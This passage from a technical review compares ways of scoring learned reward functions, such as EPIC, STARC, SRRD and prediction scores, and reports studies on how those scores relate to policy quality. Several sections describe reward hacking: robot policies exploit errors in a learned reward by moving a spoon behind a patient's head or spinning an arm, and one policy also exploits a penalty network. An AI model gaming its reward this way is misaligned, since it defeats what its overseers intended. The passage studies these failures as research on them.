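Skalse and colleagues prove that if a source of data doesn't determine how reward is divided between an action's outcomes, the learned reward could be almost anything wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of those outcomes. Demonstrations of an expert's policy have this weakness, but comparisons of trajectories largely avoid it, because people see each outcome and can say which they prefer. If a robot will work in a new environment, we therefore have a reason to want a score that also counts differences in reward that don't affect the best policy in the original one.

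### EPIC and the size of the loss

EPIC, one of the measures that Ellis and colleagues tried, is the best known of several distances that compare two reward functions directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced it as the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step removes potential shaping by putting each reward in a standard form:

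$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here a is an action, and S, S′ and A are situations and actions drawn at random. Shaping changes the first term by $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ and the average by exactly the opposite amount, so it cancels. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

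$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

EPIC is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. It uses a correlation that does not depend on scale, so it needs no refitting.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

The factor $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. K measures how much more often the two best policies take any one step than that step appears in the coverage distribution. The bound can be very loose. In a grid with 100 positions and four actions, a uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the bound then multiplies the distance by up to 12.8 million times the size of the reward. A coverage distribution closer to the steps that the policies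 take gives a tighter bound, but finding one may require training the policies first.

### The rho-projection

In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the rho-projection to help a system search for rewards that explain an expert's demonstrations. They take one demonstration and a set of random trajectories with the same starting point and length. The projection of a reward is the exponential of the demonstration's reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the trajectories. Ellis and colleagues use a version without a demonstration, which gives one number for every trajectory in a fixed set. They then compare two rewards by measuring the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers.

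Those numbers are the probabilities that a Bradley-Terry chooser with beta = 1 would pick each trajectory from the whole set in a single query. For a set of two trajectories, the rho distance is the difference in choice probability times $\sqrt 2$, so it is much more closely related to the log-likelihood than EPIC is.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the projection if the trajectories are long enough, or if they all end in the same situation. They also argue that the projection is the same for all rewards that lead to the same policy, assuming a noisy policy that picks trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. Doubling the reward changes this noisy policy but not the optimal policy, so the projection depends on the reward's scale.

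The next table shows how differently these measures treat the kitchen rewards. The correlation column gives the result of EPIC's second step. It treats each outcome as a single step and assumes there is no shaping to remove. The true reward is again 2, 1, 0.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Correlation distance | Rho distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 20, 19, 0 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3, 3.2, −3 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
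| 2, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The rho distance puts 20, 19, 0 closest to the truth because that reward has the right gap between the two most likely choices, and dropped cups have little weight. It puts the correct reward, scaled to a tenth of its size, about as far away as the reward with the wrong favourite. The correlation distance doesn't depend on size, but it puts 2, 0, 1, which has the right favourite, farther from the truth than 3, 3.2, −3, which doesn't.

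### STARC and a stronger guarantee

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC for comparing regret with the size of the reward. They argue that regret should be compared with the range of results the robot can achieve, from the worst policy to the best, and prove that a small EPIC distance does not limit regret measured this way. They also prove a more general version of Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for EPIC, but the loss it allows can be as large as everything the robot could gain.

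For example, suppose a phone in the kitchen rings at random during half of the deliveries, and the true and learned rewards both subtract 1,000 points when it does. The robot can't affect the phone, and on everything it can affect, the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. But the robot's actions change each reward by only a point or so. If we again treat each delivery as a single step, the correlation is almost perfect and the distance is about 0.002, yet a robot that follows the learned reward will do the worst thing it can. A prediction score on random pairs would detect the error, because in half of the pairs the phone rings in both runs or in neither, so the choice depends only on the delivery.

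The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances avoid this problem. Each one first removes differences due to shaping or to moving reward between the outcomes of an action. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. In the example with the two arms, the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 with the old arm and above 0 with the new one.

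Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible regret. The upper bound means that switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward can lose at most a fixed multiple of the distance, measured as a share of the achievable range of true reward. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, some such switch loses a lot of true reward. EPIC can't have such a lower bound, since it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

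Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for the STARC distance built most similarly to it, and 0.87 for another STARC distance. The STARC distances are a clear improvement, although the environments were randomly generated and had 32 states each.

Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that two equivalent rewards were quite different.

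### Too few steps to compare

The standard form in EPIC averages over steps between all pairs of situations, including steps that no robot could take. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines what happens when most of those steps are missing from the data. A grid with 100 positions has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but a robot that moves only to neighbouring squares can take fewer than 400 of them.

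Researchers applied random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times in a small example with eight situations, and checked whether EPIC's first stage, which standardises the reward, removed it. With complete data, the standardised reward was the same every time. Its standard deviation was 2.8 with about a third of the steps missing from the data, and 7.4 with about three quarters missing. When data were missing, shaping that should have cancelled therefore looked like a real difference between rewards.

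Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses averages that rely more on steps likely to be in the data. To test it, they inferred or defined rewards for different agents and tried to identify each agent from the rewards closest to its own. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. In StarCraft II with hand-made rewards, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 67% for EPIC. The advantage was largest for hand-made rewards, to which the researchers often added the kind of shaping that SRRD removes. They did not include STARC in these tests. They object that it requires estimating the long-run value of a policy, which can take about as much computation as the policy training that direct comparisons are meant to avoid.

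### What a person's answers can supply

EPIC, STARC and SRRD all require a numerical true reward for each step, which a person who picks one of two videos does not provide.

| Measure | Differences that have no effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided score, beta refitted | Constants, overall scale | Choices and a choice model |
| Rho distance | Constants | Choice probabilities over a whole set |
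| EPIC | Shaping, scale | True reward for steps between all situations |
| STARC | Shaping, scale, reward moved between outcomes | True reward for steps, samples from the environment, a policy's value |
| SRRD | Shaping, scale | True reward for the sampled steps |

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data and measuring other rewards against it. Since EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. But the stand-in's distance can't be measured without the true reward, so a stand-in learned from choices has to be tested some other way first, most likely with a prediction score.

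The rho distance is a partial exception. Its square is the multi-option version of the error that the Brier score measures, so researchers could use a person's choices to estimate which of two learned rewards is closer to that person's choice probabilities. But the person would have to pick from the whole set each time, which is hard with 20 videos.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation between a person's preferences and the order that a reward implies. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are opposite, and it works with a partial ranking. It doesn't require a true reward or a beta. On the three kitchen trajectories, rewards of 20, 19, 0 score 1, while rewards of 3, 3.2, −3 and rewards of 2, 0, 1 both score 0.33 because each gets one of the three pairs wrong.

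The coefficient can also compare distributions of trajectories, such as those a policy produces. This lets it detect some errors in the sizes of reward gaps that a ranking of single trajectories misses. Suppose the person also ranks the bold policy, which risks dropping the cup. Under the true reward it belongs between a perfect delivery and a small spill, but the rewards 20, 19, 0 put it below the small spill. One of the six pairs is now in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.67. Such comparisons are useful because, as Skalse and colleagues showed, a complete set of preferences between gambles determines the relative sizes of all the reward gaps between trajectories, without any assumption about how often people make mistakes.

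## Accurate predictions that lead to bad behaviour

All of these measures depend on which options they compare. A prediction score is an average over a query set, but a policy trained on the learned reward moves towards the options with the highest learned reward. The query set may contain few or none of those options.

### Averages and extremes

Suppose the tea robot has a fourth option, D, in which it throws the cup onto the table. The true reward of D is −3, but the learned reward is 5, perhaps because the cup arrives quickly. The learned reward is exactly right for A, B and C, so it gets the best possible score, −0.51, on a query set with only those trajectories. However, a robot that maximises the learned reward will throw the cup every time.

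If only one query in 1,000 offers A or D, a large error on that query hardly changes the score. The person almost always picks A, but the learned reward gives that choice a probability of 0.05. The divergence on this query is about 3, yet the average score is only 0.003 below its ceiling. That gap is too small to detect with 1,000 answers, because the standard error of the score is about 0.016.

Coverage is the extent to which the queries include the kinds of options that matter once a policy optimises the reward. To quantify it, suppose that no comparison is more than K times as common among those that matter for the policy as in the query set. The average divergence on the comparisons that matter is then at most K times the average over the query set. In the example, only the comparison between A and D matters, so K is 1,000, and an average divergence of 0.003 allows a divergence of up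 to 3 on that comparison.

Optimisation also favours options with overestimated rewards when the errors are random. Suppose the true rewards of 1,000 options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds to each an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The highest learned reward will be about 4.6 on average, but half of that is error. The chosen option's true reward is about 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the best option. The loss is moderate, and the chosen option is still much better than a typical one. Systematic errors, like the one about throwing cups, can do much more damage.

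### A decisive query asked only once

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that more data does not always solve the problem. The proof uses an abstract construction with four options and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It fits the tea robot well if a spill subtracts 1 point from the reward and turning the cup's handle towards the guest adds 0.1 points.

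The person answers n queries. In all but one, both deliveries involve a spill and differ only in what the robot does with the handle. The remaining query compares a spill with a clean delivery, and the robot leaves the handle alone in both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the spill in this query with probability 0.27. The table shows the maximum-likelihood reward for large n when the person picks the spill.

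| Delivery | Queries that include it | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill, handle turned | n − 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Spill, handle not turned | n | −1 | 1.36 |
| No spill, handle not turned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No spill, handle turned | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many queries about the handle bring its learned value close to the true 0.1. But there is only one answer about spills, so fitting raises their learned value until it stops at 1.36, and it stops there only because Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights. A robot that maximises this reward spills the tea, turns the handle, and loses 1 point compared with the best delivery.

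By the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The proof uses an approximation that is valid only for n above 500, but checking the smaller cases shows that the result holds there too. The expected loss is in fact at least 0.26 at every sample size, because the unlucky answer always has a probability of 0.27.

Meanwhile, the learned reward gets better and better at predicting answers to queries like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues measure its error in a data-weighted norm, which is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps over the queries:

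$$\lVert \hat w-w^*\rVert_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat d_i-d_i\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat w$ and $w^*$ are the learned and true weights, and $\hat d_i$ and $d_i$ are the learned and true gaps on query i. With m features, the norm is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where C depends on how large the rewards can be. So the error in this norm shrinks to zero as n grows.

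In the example, the gap on the decisive query is wrong by 2.36 at every sample size, but it is only one of n terms in the average. If the handle's value is exactly right, the norm is 0.075 with 1,000 queries and 0.0075 with 100,000. The prediction score also averages over the queries, so with 1,000 queries, the learned reward's expected score on fresh answers to the same queries is only 0.0006 below the ceiling.

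### Pessimism about what the data leave open

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is a pessimistic estimate. The system keeps every set of weights that is close enough to the maximum-likelihood fit in the data-weighted norm, and it judges each policy by the worst of them. Leaving out a small term that keeps the matrix invertible, a policy's pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat w\cdot(\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert$$

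The first term is the learned reward of the policy's average features, $\phi_\pi$, relative to a reference option with features v. The second term is a penalty that is large when the policy differs from the reference in ways that the queries rarely tested. In the penalty, f bounds how far the weights may be from the fit, and the matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the options in the queries differed in each feature.

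The next table applies this to the tea robot after the unlucky answer. There are 1,000 queries, the reference is the clean delivery without the handle turned, and f is just large enough to include the true weights.

| Delivery | Learned reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill, handle turned | 1.46 | 2.36 | −0.90 |
| Spill, handle not turned | 1.36 | 2.36 | −1.00 |
| No spill, handle not turned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
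| No spill, handle turned | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The robot now picks the best delivery. With only 100 queries, the penalty for turning the handle would be 0.24, and the robot would make a clean delivery without turning it, losing just 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\rVert$$

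where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The second factor measures coverage. The queries don't have to cover every option, only the difference between the best policy and the reference. In the example, this factor is about 1 even though the person never saw the best delivery, because queries about spilled tea reveal what turning the handle is worth. That inference depends on the reward being a weighted sum of known features. If guests cared about the handle only when the tea arrived unspilled, those queries would reveal nothing about it.

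The choice of reference can also determine whether pessimism works. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data. In their construction, that is the spill without the handle turned, which appears in every query. With this reference and the same f, pessimism penalises the clean deliveries, because only one query compares them with a spill. The robot would spill the tea at every sample size, whichever way the person answered the decisive query. So pessimism is safe only if the data connect the reference to good behaviour, and checking this requires some idea of what good behaviour is.

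Asking the decisive query again is simpler. Zhu and colleagues note that an active learner could look for pairs whose feature differences are least covered by earlier queries. In this example, that rule would pick the comparison between a spill and a clean delivery. Asking that query 11 times instead of once reduces the chance that most answers favour the spill from 27% to 5%.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

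The construction shows the worst case, but *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of failure on three ordinary robotics tasks with plenty of data. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

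The researchers trained an expert policy on each task's true reward and made it take random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave 324 trajectories of very different quality. They used the true reward to choose the preferred trajectory in every pair, producing 52,326 preferences. They then fitted a neural network reward to these preferences by maximum likelihood, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, and trained policies on it. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds.

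| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Three seeds are few, but the differences in success are too large for this to matter much.

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth along one direction instead of the absolute distance. In most of the trajectories, the robot approached the mouth from the front. While the spoon is in front of the face, both distances shrink as it gets closer, so they rank trajectories in the same order. Past the mouth, the absolute distance grows again, while the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling. A reward based on the signed distance therefore keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the patient's head, and the trained policy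 moved it there.

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. The learned reward correctly ranked folded arms below arms that reached the target, but fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The trained policy spun much faster than any training trajectory, and at that speed a tiny error in the reward for rotation outweighed everything else. When the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs, Reacher's performance improved drastically. This did not help with feeding, because the distance between spoon and mouth is a relevant input that the network had learned to use wrongly.

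A policy can also behave badly because it was poorly trained on a good reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies, the one trained on it and the one trained on the true reward. If training had failed, the first policy should have scored low even under the learned reward. But it scored higher than the second on all three tasks, with 45.0 against 3.4 for Reacher, 277.2 against 124.0 for feeding and 16.6 against 10.3 for itch scratching. The bad behaviour therefore came from the learned reward rather than from poor training.

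The same check can also show that the learned reward did not cause the bad behaviour. In a simpler task, a simulated cheetah has to run, and its true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With the full set of preferences, the policy trained on the learned reward ran poorly. It scored only 191 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 on the same measure. The poor running therefore came from the policy training, which failed to find a policy with a higher learned reward.

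More data raised accuracy on all three main tasks, but the policies did not always improve. Going from 780 to 52,326 preferences raised accuracy for feeding from 0.891 to 0.976 and the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603. For Reacher, accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966, while the true reward of the trained policy fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues report accuracy rather than log-likelihood. They stopped training each network when its log-likelihood on validation data stopped improving, so the log-likelihoods were probably good, but a few confident mistakes can lower log-likelihood without changing accuracy much. Log-likelihood might have given some warning in Reacher, where removing the irrelevant inputs also slightly improved test accuracy. It could hardly have revealed the error in the feeding task, since few if any of the trajectories went behind the patient's head.

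Direct distances between reward functions have the same weakness. Measured by EPIC distance, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the trajectories used for learning (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.707 against 0.598).

### How optimisation strengthens a spurious feature

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the same mechanism with a formula for language models. Suppose the learned reward of a response is

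$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

where q is the probability that the response is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that people's choices happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The trained model then produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Gans includes a two-point example in which this training lowers the share of acceptable responses, even though the reward looks predictive on the training data.

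Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and s is 1 for a confident tone and 0 otherwise. In the comparisons used for training, the confident responses are also the acceptable ones, so r ranks every pair correctly. In use, the model gives a plain response with q = 0.9 in 90% of cases and a confident one with q = 0.2 in the rest. The plain response has a reward of 0.45 and the confident one 0.60.

| Penalty λ | Share of confident responses | Share of acceptable responses |
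|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 20% |

Every row uses the same reward function, so the score on any fixed query set is also the same. Only the strength of the optimisation changes. A developer therefore can't determine from a prediction score alone how far it is safe to optimise a reward.

### Better predictions without better policies

Conversely, rewards that differ in how well they predict choices can lead to equally good policies. Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF, which updates its estimates with an extended Kalman filter, against four other ways of tracking uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method received 68 simulated answers, of which roughly 5% to 15% were mistaken, and the researchers computed its log-likelihood on 3,000 test queries as the answers came in.

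On a normalised measure of log-likelihood over the whole course of learning, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than an ensemble of networks, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout (p < 0.001 for each). It scored only 0.01 higher than a slower sampling method (p = 0.064). Its probabilities were also well calibrated: choices it gave an 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. It had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, although that test covered one task and three seeds.

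Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the policies from all five methods performed about equally well, and did as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge the "marked difference" in log-likelihood and do not claim that their method leads to better policies.

The policy test was not very sensitive, so this doesn't show that prediction is irrelevant to behaviour. The policies learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Zhou and Biyik point out that when the recordings come from experts, the reward can have little effect on this kind of training, because copying the experts is enough. They also normalised the rewards before training the policies, which removed differences in overall scale. Those differences affect the log-likelihood, so they may explain part of PreferenceEKF's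 lead, but they could not have affected the policies.

Offline training also keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, which may explain why none of the learned rewards failed as badly as those of Tien and colleagues. Their policies were free to try anything and found the regions where the learned reward was too high. Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policies closer to the data by training a second network to recognise behaviour unlike the training trajectories and subtracting a penalty based on its output. The results got worse at every penalty strength they tried, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the second network as well.

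### Looking for better query sets

Drawing queries from the setting where the robot will work, as Ellis and colleagues recommend, protects against a change of robot or kitchen. It would not have prevented the failures in the feeding task, where the robots learned and worked in the same simulated room. Their behaviour changed, and because the new behaviour depended on the learned reward, nobody could have sampled it before training a policy.

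After training, though, the score can be very informative if the person compares a typical feeding trajectory from each policy. Under the true reward, the trajectory from the policy trained on the learned reward gets −27 and the other gets 129, so the person would pick the second. Under the learned reward, the first is 153 points ahead, so at beta 1 the log-probability of the person's choice is −153. Researchers who score a reward should therefore include comparisons between the trained policy and the best alternative they have. They should report these comparisons separately, because even this mistake would lower the average by only 0.09 if it were mixed in with the 1,770 test pairs.

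A system can also use such comparisons to correct the reward and then continue training the policy, as Christiano and colleagues did. Tien and colleagues tried this with simulated answers. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older trajectories, and briefly retrained both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but success and true reward remained poor. Refreshing the queries is therefore not always enough, though they call this a preliminary exploration, and longer retraining or more weight on the new comparisons might have worked better.

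If no new trajectories are available, a system can still choose carefully among the old ones. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this on six small grid worlds with misleading clues in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In trajectories where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a sign of success, so a learned reward may favour calm water over reaching the goal.

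Choosing individual comparisons by information gain was often no better than ordinary preference learning. In the simplest world, the average true return was 7.3 with information gain and 12.9 without, but both varied so much over five seeds that the difference means little. Chen and colleagues did better with a method that picks whole trajectories by information gain, sorts them into one ranked list and derives a preference for every pair. It raised the average return in the simplest world to 18.1 and had the highest average in five of the six worlds, though they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Sorting gets more comparisons out of the same answers, but it can't add behaviour that is missing from the recorded trajectories.

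Refreshing the queries also makes progress harder to measure, because each new query set has its own maximum achievable score. Fixed benchmarks for language-model rewards avoid this problem, but their test pairs become outdated as the models change. Even a fresh sample can miss rare disasters. If a policy throws the cup in one run out of 1,000, a sample of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of including no such run.

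## Prediction scores and results in language-model training

Language-model developers still rely on fixed benchmarks because training a policy on every candidate reward model would cost too much. Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy, although developers typically fit reward models by maximising log-likelihood.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and scores them on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, a reward model has to give its highest reward to the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Only the sixth area, Ties, takes the size of the gaps between rewards into account. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A reward model scores better there if the gap between right and wrong answers is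 wider than the gap between the highest-rewarded and lowest-rewarded right answers.

Accuracy has practical advantages. It doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so there is no need to refit beta. It also works for generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write which is better, often without giving a probability. It suits questions with a verified answer too, where there is no choice probability to predict.

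In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually reach at most 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out data of ordinary human preferences. They argue that the training process suffers from "objective mismatch". Developers train the reward model to agree with recorded preferences, train the policy to get high reward, and then judge the policy by other tests. Progress on one of these may not carry over to the next.

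### When accuracy and log-likelihood disagree

Suppose we test three reward models on the same 100 pairs of responses. The confident model gives its higher-ranked response a probability of 0.99 in every pair and ranks 80 pairs correctly. The cautious model always gives its higher-ranked response a probability of 0.70 and ranks 70 pairs correctly. The selective model gives a probability of 0.99 in 50 pairs and ranks all of them correctly. In the other 50, it gives the two responses almost equal rewards and ranks 25 pairs correctly.

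| Reward model | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood | After refitting beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Cautious | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Selective | 75% | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The confident model scores higher than the cautious one on accuracy but lower on log-likelihood, because each of its 20 mistakes contributes −4.6 to the log-likelihood. This disagreement is only a problem of scale. Refitting beta lowers the confident model's probabilities from 0.99 to 0.80, and the two measures then rank the models in the same order.

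Refitting doesn't determine whether the confident or the selective model is better. The selective model makes more ranking mistakes, but only where its gaps are tiny, so the size of a gap indicates how reliable the ranking is. Accuracy doesn't measure this, since a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.001 or 5.

### Accurate reward models that train policies slowly

The size of the gaps between rewards strongly affects reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. The adjustment is larger the further the reward is from the average, so the policy hardly changes if all the responses get nearly the same reward.

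Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here y and y′ are independent responses from the policy, and $\bar r$ is their average reward. Let V be this variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the policy's average reward by a given amount is at least

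$$t\ge\frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

where C depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of the responses and the network. If every gap shrinks to a thousandth of its size, V falls by a factor of a million, and for the same C the minimum time grows a hundredfold. The bound covers increases in the true reward as well as in the learned one.

Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the training objective almost flat at the starting point. Razin and colleagues prove that the slope can't soon become steep either, because the higher derivatives are small too. If it could, the flat start would do little harm. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and exactly known gradients.

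Accuracy does not appear in the bound. In the next example, a policy gives each of three sensible responses a third of the time and almost never gives a fourth response, which is gibberish.

| Response | True reward | Compressed reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The compressed model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the flawed model reverses B and C. But the reward variance is about 0.00007 for the compressed model and 0.20 for the flawed one. The compressed model's variance is so low because nearly all of its range separates sensible responses from gibberish, which this policy hardly ever produces. If training adjusts a separate number for each response, the true reward initially rises 45 times as fast with the flawed model.

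Razin and colleagues prove a much more extreme version for policies of this simple kind. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that misranks nearly every pair but still raises the true reward quickly, because it gives a high reward to a single good response. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful.

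For their main experiment, they used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between true reward values without changing their ranking. All the rewards were on a common scale.

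| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general. In the more convincing direct comparison, the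 compressed reward never misranked a pair but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did.

For the first couple of passes, one of the learned rewards even did better than the true reward. This advantage was temporary because, with longer training, the gains from learned rewards level off sooner and can reverse. High variance isn't enough either. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

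### Whether log-likelihood avoids the problem

Log-likelihood responds to the size of the gaps, so it avoids this objection in the example with gibberish when beta is fixed at 1. With soft labels, the compressed model then scores −0.69 on the three pairs of sensible responses, no better than a coin flip, and the flawed model scores −0.66. Log-likelihood therefore favours the model that trains the policy faster. But refitting beta on those pairs, the step that makes log-likelihoods comparable, reverses the order. The compressed model's gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones, so refitting hides how small they are.

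One could also multiply the rewards before training the policy. Razin and colleagues warn that this amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients along with the signal. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends.

A high log-likelihood doesn't guarantee fast training. The theorem applies to every reward function, including the true one, which has the best possible expected log-likelihood if people follow the choice model. If the true reward hardly differs between the responses a policy tends to write, a reward model that predicts choices perfectly will train that policy slowly. In the experiment, the true reward had a lower variance than all five learned rewards, and training with it started more slowly than with one of them.

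Log-likelihood can rule out a learned reward that is flat where the true reward is not. This works only if beta stays fixed and the test pairs come from the policy that will be trained, since poor coverage can hide flatness as well as errors. The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so it doesn't imply that a reward model with a better log-likelihood will train a policy faster.

### Selecting among sampled answers

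Best-of-N sampling picks the top-scoring response, so only the order of the rewards matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. We should therefore expect accuracy to predict the results well.

In the largest test, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt with one language model, took the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest, and graded those responses on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and factual knowledge. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its top-scored responses. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among models of similar quality. Scores on Ties, the only area of RewardBench 2 that takes gap sizes into account, correlated less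 strongly with the results. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar questions in the other tests.

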